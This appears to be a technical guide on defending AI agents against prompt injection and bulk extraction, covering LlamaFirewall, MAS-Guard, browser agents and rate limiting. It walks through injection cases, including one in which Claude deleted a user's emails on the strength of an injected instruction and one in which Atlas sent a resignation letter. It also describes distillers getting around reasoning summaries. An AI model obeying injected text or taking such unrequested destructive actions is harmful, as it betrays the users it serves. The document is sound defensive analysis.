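1. An attacker hides a comment on a review site. It tells the agent to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an outside address.
2. Prompt Guard 2 scans the page when the agent loads it. If it detects the injection, LlamaFirewall drops the page.
3. If Prompt Guard 2 misses the injection, the agent may begin to summarise the chat. AlignmentCheck compares this with the request for a holiday plan and halts the agent.
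4. The agent never sends the summary.

Meta tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out ordinary tasks while exposed to injected text meant to divert them. The table combines results from *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026), a developer guide, with those for the stricter Prompt Guard setting from *Cybersecurity for Agents*.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
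| None | 17.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, with useful work reduced by 3% | 3.3% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck | 1.75% |

The combination stopped nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 47.7% to 42.7%, a loss of about one in ten of the tasks they could do without a guardrail. Most of that loss must come from AlignmentCheck, because Prompt Guard 2 at its milder setting reduced task completion very little.

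On these figures, a small classifier with a strict threshold does nearly as well as AlignmentCheck alone and costs much less to run. The comparison probably understates the value of AlignmentCheck, whose main advantage is in catching injections that contain no suspicious wording. In another of Meta's examples, an agent reads on a travel website that it can "better complete the vacation-planning task" by first sending the customer's passport scans to an outside server. Meta lists AlignmentCheck as the only LlamaFirewall component that covers this kind of attack.

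AlignmentCheck's false positive rate is uncertain. On a private Meta dataset, it detected 83% of attacks with 2.5% false positives. In the tests that Wizwand lists, LlamaFirewall as a whole caught 37 of 38 attacks but flagged 21 harmless cases. The other systems' false positive rates imply that the test had about 55 harmless cases, which would put LlamaFirewall's rate at about 38%. The test was small, but it gives operators reason to measure the rate on their own tasks rather than assume it will be 2.5%.

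AlignmentCheck also depends on how much of the agent's reasoning is available to it. If the agent writes down little or none, AlignmentCheck can examine only the tool calls and answers, and may not detect a changed goal until the agent tries to act on it.

### When the action check is worth its cost

The AgentDojo results allow a rough estimate of when to add AlignmentCheck to Prompt Guard 2. Among tasks that contain an injection, it lowers the share of successful attacks by 5.75 percentage points, from 7.5% to 1.75%. Suppose it also causes the whole five-point loss of useful work, and that the same loss applies to tasks without an injection. If a failed task costs 1, a successful attack costs *M*, and *q* is the share of tasks that contain an injection, the check is worthwhile when

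0.0575 × *q* × *M* > 0.05, or *q* > 0.87 / *M*.

With *M* = 9, the check is worthwhile only once nearly one task in ten contains an injection. That is unlikely for a moderate-tier system, so a small classifier is usually enough there. With *M* = 999, the check is worthwhile once more than about one task in 1,150 contains an injection. A high-tier agent that reads web pages or incoming email all day could plausibly reach that rate, but one that reads only files written by the company's own staff probably would not.

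The calculation leaves out the check's running cost and the delay it adds. A cent per task is negligible compared with the harm from a stolen password, but it adds up for a company whose agents sort millions of emails. The operator can reduce both the cost and the delay by running the check only before actions that change something or send data out. For example, an agent could read a calendar entry without the check but would need it before sharing the calendar with a stranger.

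In the low tier, an internal drafting aid without tools needs at most a pattern scanner that logs what it finds. In the highest tier, the danger is often an undisguised request for help with weapons or hacking, which an injection detector is not designed to recognise.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared six guardrails for agents that control physical machines, such as robots, and consistently found a similar trade-off among stopping attacks, allowing ordinary tasks and keeping the guardrail efficient.

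### MAS-Guard keeps more of the useful work

Stopping the agent is disruptive when the guardrail is wrong. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Oracle that blocks only clear violations. Otherwise, it can send its objection back to the agent for correction, or pause and ask the user to confirm. Like a fallback to a weaker model, these milder responses let the operator act on weaker evidence.

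The system has a local layer that checks what each agent receives and does. A language model with 26 billion total parameters runs three checks: one for injections in the user's messages, one for injections in tool results, and one for actions the user did not ask for. The last check skips actions that only read data.

A second layer covers systems in which several agents work together. The developer writes a charter for each agent that defines its role and the content it may send or receive. Fixed rules also determine which agents can contact each other. In one example, an agent that queries a database cannot contact the email service directly, which makes it harder for an injection in the database to leak private records.

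Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks, using agents based on three models. Without a guardrail, between 27.1% and 30.9% of attacks succeeded. MAS-Guard reduced this to between 4.2% and 8.8%. On harmless tasks, agents with MAS-Guard performed either better than agents without it or within the margin of error.

More than half of the improvement for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, comes from the OverThink benchmark, whose attacks waste computing power by making the model reason for far longer than a question needs. This is a real harm, but a different one from stealing data or taking over an agent, and LlamaFirewall did nothing to prevent it. The last column below shows the GPT-5.6 Terra results without OverThink, which supplied just over a third of all the attacks.

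| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded, all benchmarks | Without OverThink |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 23.0% |
| MAS-Guard's fixed rules only | 26.4% | 22.6% |
| LlamaFirewall | 22.1% | 14.9% |
| MAS-Guard's local layer only | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Full MAS-Guard | 4.8% | 7.5% |

MAS-Guard still comes first, but its lead over LlamaFirewall shrinks from more than fourfold to twofold. The charters also matter more without OverThink. They account for most of the difference between the local layer and the full system, because the fixed rules alone achieve little.

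In one test case, a request to set a quiz for one student expanded into access to every student's records. The local layer allowed the request, and it broke none of the fixed rules about routes and formats. But the check against the charter blocked it because the agent's role did not cover those records.

LlamaFirewall's performance also depends heavily on the test. It stopped nine in ten otherwise successful attacks on AgentDojo, but fewer than one in five across these six benchmarks. But it met the researchers' standard for useful work with GPT-5.6 Terra, so the loss of useful work on AgentDojo may not occur everywhere.

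A much cheaper defence marks outside text as untrusted to try to restore the missing boundary between instructions and data. Only 9.0% of attacks then succeeded, but the agent did too little useful work to meet the researchers' standard. The markings almost eliminated the OverThink attacks but did not reduce leaks of private data in another benchmark.

The main drawback of MAS-Guard's extra layer is the work of writing good charters. Kachuee and colleagues used an AI coding agent to draft theirs, but they say developers must check and maintain their own. A charter can leave gaps if it is too permissive or block legitimate work if it is too strict. The effort makes sense for a bank with several agents that share customer records, but a shop with one chatbot and no tools would gain little from the extra layer.

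### A detector guarantees nothing

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) placed a simple filter between an agent and its tools and reported perfect security with high usefulness on four public benchmarks, including AgentDojo. If a simple filter can stop every attack in a benchmark, the benchmark is too easy to show how a defence would cope with a skilled attacker.

Adaptive attacks have defeated most published detectors. Meta lists them as a limitation of Prompt Guard 2, and LlamaFirewall's 1.75% attack success rate comes from a test that did not include them. A detector can lower the share of attacks that succeed, but it cannot guarantee that any given attack will fail.

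If each attempt has an independent 1.75% chance of success, an attacker who makes 40 attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Planting text on 40 web pages takes little effort, so the operator of a high-tier agent should assume that an injection will eventually get through and use permissions and confirmations to limit the damage.

The operator should also not treat a clean result as proof that text is safe. A web page that passes the detector still comes from an untrusted source, and an agent that has read it should not gain access to payments or passwords just because the page passed.

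## Claude for Chrome: when the agent's input is the open web

A browser agent is a model that reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms in a user's web browser. Anthropic began testing one, Claude for Chrome, with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025 and had opened it to everyone on a paid plan by December. The company now calls it Claude in Chrome.

An agent like this belongs in the high tier because strangers can write what it reads, and it can often see the user's private accounts and act in them. Anthropic describes a user who asks Claude to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email looks like an enquiry from a vendor but contains white text, invisible to the user, with an instruction to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. If the attack works, the user may notice only the drafts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for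 Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

Web pages give attackers even more places to hide instructions, including adverts, embedded documents, tab titles, web addresses and invisible form fields. Fortune (2025) reported an attack on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, that used buttons with hidden "copy to clipboard" actions. A filter that checked only the visible text of a page would miss all of these.

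### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a design rule for agents. Until detectors can reliably catch prompt injection, an agent should do no more than two of these things in one session:

- process input from untrustworthy sources
- use private data or sensitive systems
- change something or communicate with the outside world

In Meta's example, an email assistant receives spam with instructions to collect the contents of the inbox and send them to the attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, if it has no access to a real inbox, or if a person checks each outgoing message. The first two restrictions work even when no detector flags the injection, but approval depends on the person noticing that something is wrong.

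A browser agent can follow the rule in similar ways, but each one makes it less useful:

| Restriction | How to apply it in a browser | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted pages only | An allowlist of approved sites | Research on the open web |
| No private data | A separate browser profile without signed-in accounts | Help with email, calendars and documents |
| No unapproved actions | A confirmation before each action | The chance to leave the agent working alone |

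An allowlist protects less than it seems to, because a company would probably include its webmail, where strangers write much of the content. Signing out is more dependable, and OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) recommends Atlas's logged-out mode whenever a task doesn't require the user's accounts.

Some tasks, such as answering emails from new customers, need all three abilities, and for these Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check. An agent can also give up an ability partway through a task. For example, it could research a supplier on the open web, then lose the ability to send anything before it opens the company's internal files. An injection from the web might still influence the agent, but it could not make it send the files out.

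The rule is meant to prevent only the worst results of prompt injection. A shopping agent without access to private data could still recommend a poor product because of instructions in a fake review.

### How Anthropic restricts Claude

Claude in Chrome can have all three abilities at once, so Anthropic combines detection with limits on what the agent may do. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes one classifier that scans untrusted content for injections before it can affect the model, and another that checks actions before they run. Both are trained detectors like those that protect simpler chatbots, but they also look for manipulated images and deceptive buttons. When a classifier flags a risk, the system blocks the action or pauses for the user's approval.

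Anthropic also blocks some categories of site, which during the pilot were financial services, adult content and pirated content. Claude can now open financial sites if the user gives permission, although Anthropic still strongly advises against using it to manage financial accounts or process medical information. For organisations that have enabled the settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the extension is off by default, and once an administrator turns it on, it can open only sites the administrator has allowed.

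Within the permitted sites, the user chooses how much to supervise. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* sets out three modes:

| Mode | What happens before Claude acts |
|---|---|
| Manually approve | The user approves a plan or each action |
| Automatically approve | Software screens each action, blocks unsafe ones and sometimes asks the user |
| Skip all approvals | Claude does not pause, and no software screens its actions |

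Automatic mode is the default in the newer side panel. Users can also give Claude standing permission to act on a particular site, but Claude must still ask before downloading a file, granting an authorisation or entering potentially sensitive information.

Anthropic's current guide forbids purchases, financial trades, account creation and permanent deletions in every mode. During the pilot, Claude could make a purchase after asking the user.

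The ban on deletions addresses an attack that worked before the pilot. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes an email that posed as a request from the user's employer to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene". The email said no further confirmation was necessary, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. If the model decides when to ask for confirmation, an injection can stop it from asking. Software outside the model should therefore enforce the most important confirmations.

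The guide's list of forbidden actions also includes "completing instructions from emails or web content". This is more of a goal than a safeguard, because software can block a payment page by its address but has no equally simple way to detect whether the model is following a stranger's instructions.

### What Anthropic's tests found

Anthropic has published several sets of browser results, but the tests differ too much for the numbers to form a trend.

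| Test | Attacks | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases from 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| August 2025, browser-specific | Four types, including hidden form fields | 35.7% | 0% |
| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | Adaptive, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, Opus 5 | 129 scenarios | 3.7% | 0% |
| September 2026, Fable 5.1 | 110 environments, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 0% |

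In August 2025, the testers ran every case in an autonomous mode that let Claude act without asking for most approvals, so the results leave out most of the protection users provide by refusing approval. Even so, Willison (2025), a software developer whose work helped inspire the Rule of Two, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". That description is fair for an agent that can read private email, since about one attack in nine still worked. The 0% in the browser-specific test is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not give the number of cases.

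The November test used an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. The safeguards from the pilot's launch had roughly halved the attack success rate in August, but against this attacker they lowered it only from 13.8% to 10.7% for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Improved safeguards cut it to 2.0%. They helped more than a better model did, since Opus 4.5 without safeguards had a rate of 8.0%. Anthropic still described a 1% success rate as a "meaningful risk". On its current safety page, Anthropic reports a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 in an internal test that also combines known techniques, but doesn't give the number of attempts.

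The 2026 tests measured the effect of auto mode, which scans incoming content and checks outgoing actions. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The September test used 110 environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. Testers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on newer ones. Reused attacks are easier to withstand than adaptive attacks on the current model and its safeguards. Without safeguards, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was 2.09% in this test and 3.7% in the earlier one, so a change in the test and its setup can look like progress.

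None of the 1,100 attack attempts against Fable 5.1 with auto mode succeeded. By the formula for certifying a missed-attack rate, the true success rate could be as high as 0.27% if the attempts are independent. But each environment supplied ten attempts, which probably had similar results. If we count each environment once, attacks could still work in up to 2.7% of environments like these.

The September test also exposed a problem with fallbacks. When Anthropic's filters flagged dangerous cybersecurity or biology content, an older model took over the session. This happened in about 16% of the attempts without injection safeguards, and those attempts included 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Opus 4.8 took over in about 120 attempts, and 20 of those attacks succeeded. The testers had written the attacks against its close predecessor, which may have made it look worse. Still, an operator that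 falls back to another model to prevent one kind of harm should check how well that model resists prompt injection.

In another test from the same system card, the security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each. With the content scanner on, 12.8% of the attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this a very permissive test, because real attackers rarely know the exact setup and repeated attempts make them easier to catch. But the browser test had no attacker of this kind, so its 0% result does not show how auto mode would cope with one.

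None of the browser tests measured false positives. An operator would need to run the agent on ordinary tasks to find out how much useful work the safeguards interrupt.

### What happens after 100 malicious pages

Suppose each malicious page has an independent 1% chance of hijacking the agent. The chance that all 100 pages fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 36.6%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

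1 − 0.99^100 = 63.4%.

A better detector delays the problem:

| Success rate per page | After 10 pages | After 100 pages | After 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that resists an attack once will usually resist it again. The formula therefore overstates the danger from 100 copies of the same page. Without safeguards, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 10 of the 110 environments. If attempts had been independent, the same overall success rate would have produced at least one success in about 26. But in those 10 environments, attacks worked 29% of the time, and an attacker who finds one of these weak points can use it against many people.

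A careful user might take years to encounter 100 malicious pages, but the developer of a popular agent has to consider all its users together. If their agents read ten million pages a day and one page in 100,000 is malicious, they encounter 100 malicious pages every day. If 1% of those attacks succeed, an average of one agent is hijacked each day.

This is why the high tier needs limits on actions as well as detection. If the agent has no means of making a payment, an injection cannot make it pay, however many malicious pages it visits. Such limits address excessive agency, which rose to third place in OWASP's 2026 list.

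Limits on an agent's actions can have gaps. An agent that cannot send email might still leak a password by opening a web address that contains it, because the request for the page would send the password to the attacker's server.

### How Google limits Gemini in Chrome

Google's browser agent guards against this kind of leak with a fixed check that lets the model open only known, public web addresses, which prevents it from making up an address that contains private data (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*).

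Google also limits which sites the agent can use for a task. If a user asks it to find a recipe and order the ingredients, the agent needs a recipe site and a grocery shop, but not the user's webmail. In Google's design, a separate component decides which sites are relevant and whether the agent may only read them or also click and type on them. The browser can withhold content from other sites, including adverts embedded in a permitted page. An injection on the recipe site could then alter the grocery order, but it could not make the agent search the user's email. Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

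Google's User Alignment Critic, a separate model, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's request. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot inject instructions into it directly. Anthropic's automatic check can see the latest screenshot, which gives it more context for judging an action but also exposes it to whatever an attacker has put on the screen. Google's approach seems safer against injection, although the critic may miss an action that is harmful only because of details on the page.

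Like Anthropic, Google scans pages for injections and asks for confirmation at sensitive points. Google's agent must ask before it opens certain banking or medical sites, which the browser recognises from a fixed list. It must also ask before signing in with a saved password, which the model cannot access directly. But Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase or a message. That is a weaker promise because it depends on the system recognising that the action is sensitive.

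Google tests these defences with automated attacks from malicious sites in a closed environment, and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches. But Parker gives no attack success rates. VentureBeat found a similar gap in the documentation for Gemini 3, which reported improvements over earlier models but no absolute rates for different uses. Buyers can compare the two companies' designs, but not how often attacks succeed against them.

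### Do people read the confirmations?

A common objection to confirmations is that people stop reading them. A browser task can involve dozens of clicks, nearly all of them harmless. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attack, a user who approves everything is right 99.99% of the time and finishes sooner than one who reads carefully. Meta acknowledges that an agent that follows the Rule of Two can still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning.

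Developers mostly respond by asking users for approval less often. Anthropic's automatic mode leaves routine actions to software, but if the software keeps blocking Claude, the system goes back to asking about each step, which gives the user more control when something may be wrong. Google asks for confirmation only at important steps and plans to adjust its site restrictions to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Meta is researching agents that could supervise other agents when human approval is impractical.

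When Claude asks for approval less often, users probably pay more attention to the remaining requests, but they also rely more on the software. In its permissions guide, Anthropic advises users to review Claude's work closely, or return to manual approval, when it involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. The automatic checks also make this mode use more of a subscriber's allowance than the others.

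OpenAI puts some of the responsibility on users, advising them to check that each action is correct and that any information the agent shares is appropriate. It also recommends narrow instructions, because a broad one like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" gives an injection more room to redirect the agent.

The wording of a confirmation also affects whether a careful user can spot an attack. In an OpenAI demonstration, a user asked Atlas to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent found a malicious email in the inbox and followed its instructions to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. A confirmation that read only "Send this email?" would have seemed normal, because the user was expecting the agent to write an email. Showing the recipient and the first line of the message would have given the user a much better chance of stopping the attack.

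## Bulk extraction of Claude's answers: rate limits that look for patterns

An attack that fails once may work on the thousandth try. Rate limits cap the number of tries without analyzing the text, but most apply to each account separately. In 2026, Anthropic accused several Chinese AI companies of spreading millions of requests over thousands of accounts to copy what its Claude models can do. To stop that, a limit has to respond to patterns across accounts.

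### How a token bucket works

A common type of rate limiter is the token bucket. Each account has a bucket of permits, called tokens, which are unrelated to the tokens of text that a language model processes. Every request uses one permit, and new permits arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full.

Suppose the bucket holds 20 permits and gains one every six seconds:

1. The bucket is full when the user's program sends 25 requests at once.
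2. The first 20 go through and empty the bucket. The limiter refuses the other five.
3. After 30 seconds, the bucket has five permits, so the program can send those five requests again.
4. If the program then stops, the bucket is full again two minutes later.

Over *t* minutes, the account can make at most 20 + 10*t* requests, which is 30 in one minute and about 14,400 in a day.

A simpler limiter counts requests in fixed windows and resets each minute. With a limit of 10 a minute, a user could send 10 requests at the end of one minute and 10 at the start of the next. A sliding window prevents this by counting requests from the last 60 seconds. A leaky bucket releases requests at a constant pace, which protects the server but delays users who send bursts.

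For language models, a limiter should count tokens as well as requests. Suppose a provider charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A 20-token question with a 200-token answer costs about half a cent. A 100,000-token contract with a 2,000-token summary costs 55 cents, over 100 times as much, yet each is one request. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so the limiter can reserve the maximum number of output tokens and release those the model doesn't use.

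Rate limits keep costs down and stop one user from taking all the capacity. They also reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make, which OWASP's AI Exchange treats as the main security reason to have them.

### Fewer attempts for an attacker

Small chances of success add up for a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 50% after 693 and 63% after 1,000. With a limit of 10 attempts a day per account, an attacker with one account needs about ten weeks to make 693 attempts, but an attacker with 100 accounts needs less than a day.

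These figures assume that attempts are independent, so they understate the danger from someone who learns from each failure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI company that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for making Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. At one request a minute per account, sending the 12,000 requests would have taken more than eight days from one account and more than two hours from 100 accounts.

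OWASP similarly calculates that an attack needing 10,000 interactions would take about a week at one interaction a minute, which gives the operator time to notice. The delay only helps if someone is watching, so OWASP recommends logging every breach of a limit and investigating where necessary. A rate limit also doesn't stop an attack that works the first time, or one the attacker has perfected on a similar model elsewhere.

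An operator can limit flagged requests more tightly than ordinary ones. Suppose a detector catches 95% of an attacker's attempts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and the operator suspends an account at its sixth flag in a day. The attacker gets six or seven attempts. If false flags are independent, a customer who sends 100 requests a day will lose access about once in five years, while one who sends 1,000 a day will lose it on 93% of days. Limiting the share of requests flagged, rather than the number, would be fairer to the second customer, although an attacker could then hide failed attempts among harmless questions.

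### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said the three Chinese companies used Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but Anthropic said these campaigns broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

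| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies that avoid politically censored subjects |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. Under the token bucket above, an account could send that many in little more than an hour. Even with a strict limit of 100 a day, it could send them within a week.

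Use per account varied around this average. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. But later campaigns also stayed well within ordinary rate limits. The table's daily averages are calculated from Anthropic's figures, including those in a letter to US lawmakers that Lawfare reported.

| Campaign in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
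|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 860 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 13 |
| Moonshot, 10 days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 6 |

Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, the largest distillation campaign it has measured. The Moonshot traffic in the table was unusual because Moonshot's own customers wrote the requests, so they look natural. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded these requests to Claude, presented the answers as its own model's, and kept at least some of them for training.

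### The companies' response and the critics' doubts

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's commerce ministry rejected a later accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and also argued that distillation is common in both countries.

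Some critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote, "How dare they steal what Anthropic stole from human programmers," according to Deep News' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*. Fortune (2026) asked where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. These objections concern whether Anthropic is entitled to complain and cast little doubt on its account of the traffic.

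A better reason for caution is that Anthropic has published only a summary of its evidence. It also has a commercial interest in the matter and used the February case to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the accusation in a joint security advisory on distillation (2026), which named all three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory gives no direct evidence of state direction.

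How much the companies gained is also uncertain, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* focuses on this question. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in the February case. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than the later campaigns collected, but it has an obvious interest in that conclusion too.

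### What gave the accounts away

Anthropic found the campaigns by looking at accounts together. The DeepSeek accounts had synchronised traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek was spreading the work across the accounts to get more answers and avoid detection. For all three companies, Anthropic also compared network addresses and request metadata (information about a request other than its text). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

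The prompts were also repetitive. A typical one, which an ordinary analyst might also write, asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". Anthropic describes variations of such a prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Changes in traffic over time were another clue. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for usage that seems too high for the subscription type.

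OWASP's control for suspicious series of inputs describes how to find repetitive prompts by measuring how similar prompts are to each other and looking for dense groups of near-copies. The operator should compare all the prompts within a period, because an attacker can put unrelated questions between the suspicious ones. A million prompts form about 500 billion pairs, so a practical system would first sort the prompts into rough groups, for example by length and opening words.

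The resellers that provide access to Claude in China make these patterns harder to detect. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. An account in such a network might send a hundred ordinary questions for every one that is useful for training.

### From slowing down to suspension

Each of these signals has innocent explanations. Colleagues share a company card, students share a university's network address, and thousands of people copy the same prompt from a tutorial. Combining the signals shows much more clearly whether someone is extracting answers in bulk.

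Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an extraction campaign, and each of three signals is 20 times as common among those accounts as among the rest. If the signals are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 20:

| Signals found | Chance that the account belongs to a campaign | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| None checked yet | 0.1% | Apply the ordinary limit |
| Shared payment card | 2% | Slow the account down |
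| Shared card and repeated prompt form | 29% | Require identity verification |
| Shared card, repeated prompt form and synchronised traffic | 89% | Suspend the account and have a person review it |

The responses follow from the blocking rule. Slowing down an innocent customer does little harm, so a small probability of extraction can justify it. Suspension could stop a company's product from working, so it needs a higher probability. The three signals are not really independent. A university team running the same test every night from ten accounts would probably show all of them, so a person should review suspensions.

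The limiter can also treat linked accounts as one customer. If 300 accounts each send 26 requests a day, none of them stands out. Together they send 7,800, and a shared limit of 1,000 a day would cut that by 87%.

Verification makes banned accounts harder to replace. Anthropic can require people to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types fraudsters exploited most often.

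Suspending accounts one by one achieves little if the attacker has spares. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts so that it can act against all its accounts at once.

The US agencies also propose making answers less useful for training without telling the account holder. SecureWorld's summary lists shallower reasoning and changes of style among the possible alterations. Secrecy stops a distiller from noticing and switching accounts, but it is a poor way to treat a customer who may be innocent. Unlike a customer who is refused, one who gets subtly worse answers may never know to complain and could rely on those answers for important work. The advisory says providers should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators, but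 a provider would first have to recognise them.

Attackers can also split their requests among several providers so that no provider sees all of them. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities, and the US agencies want more of this sharing. SecureWorld notes that competing companies have no established system for it, and that the advisory doesn't specify who should run one or what legal protection they would need.

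### Making each answer less useful to copy

An operator that cannot find every account can still reduce what each one collects. The campaigns particularly targeted Claude's reasoning, the steps it works through before answering, because another model can learn from it how to solve problems. Claude now returns only a summary of this reasoning and an encrypted reference, which Anthropic's software can use to retrieve the original later in the conversation.

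According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the reference, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn the reference back into the full reasoning. Anthropic has since blocked new API accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation, a common technique for exposing the reasoning. This restriction began with Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic had already strengthened its filter against distillation when it launched Claude Fable 5.

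Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), describes the result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. However, Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and distillers can still train on ordinary answers.

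The new defences also affect legitimate users. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false positive rate below 0.1% and adds that customers may have to pay for blocked requests. If the rate were 0.1% per request and the errors were independent, a customer whose agents make 1,000 requests a day would have a 63% chance of at least one false block each day.

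### Limits for each tier

Few operators need to monitor patterns across accounts. A sports club's chatbot has no abilities worth copying, and its main risk is a large bill.

| Risk tier | Suitable limits |
|---|---|
| Low | A fixed daily cap for each user and a monthly budget |
| Moderate | A token bucket for each account or network address, with limits on text as well as requests, and a cap on total use |
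| High | The same, plus limits on tool use and flagged requests, and alerts for suspicious series of inputs |
| Highest | The same, plus monitoring across accounts, identity checks and sharing of signals with other providers |

In the moderate tier, a public chatbot often has no user accounts, so the operator has to limit requests by network address. A whole office may share one address. If 200 people share an allowance of 10 requests a minute, each gets an average of three an hour. A cap on total use can stop an attack from many addresses, but it also lets an attacker shut out everyone else by using it up. The operator should set the cap well above normal demand and get an alert before use reaches it.

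In the high tier, OWASP recommends limiting an agent's tool calls and outside requests, with tighter limits for agents that read untrusted content. This fits the execution budgets in its security standard. But some high-tier systems should not have strict limits, because refusing a genuine request could be worse than allowing an attacker more attempts. OWASP's examples include emergency dispatch, medical triage and real-time fraud detection.

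Distillation is a concern in the highest tier because the copy probably won't have the original model's safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help someone gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If that is right, a filter that blocks questions about weapons cannot prevent the copying by itself, so the developer also has to watch for bulk extraction of harmless-looking answers.

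### Heavy users and privacy

Volume alone is a poor way to tell an attacker from a legitimate customer. Google cited an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. A business whose agents send 1,000 requests a day would reach the same total in 100 days. Researchers who test a model systematically also produce long series of similar prompts, as OWASP acknowledges.

Providers can let heavy users describe their work in advance and get a higher limit for it. A company that plans to classify a million product reviews could register the job, so that repetitive prompts from its accounts would not count as suspicious. Registration won't help a small developer whose app suddenly becomes popular. When usage grows unexpectedly, the provider should slow the account down and ask for an explanation before suspending it, and offer a quick appeal.

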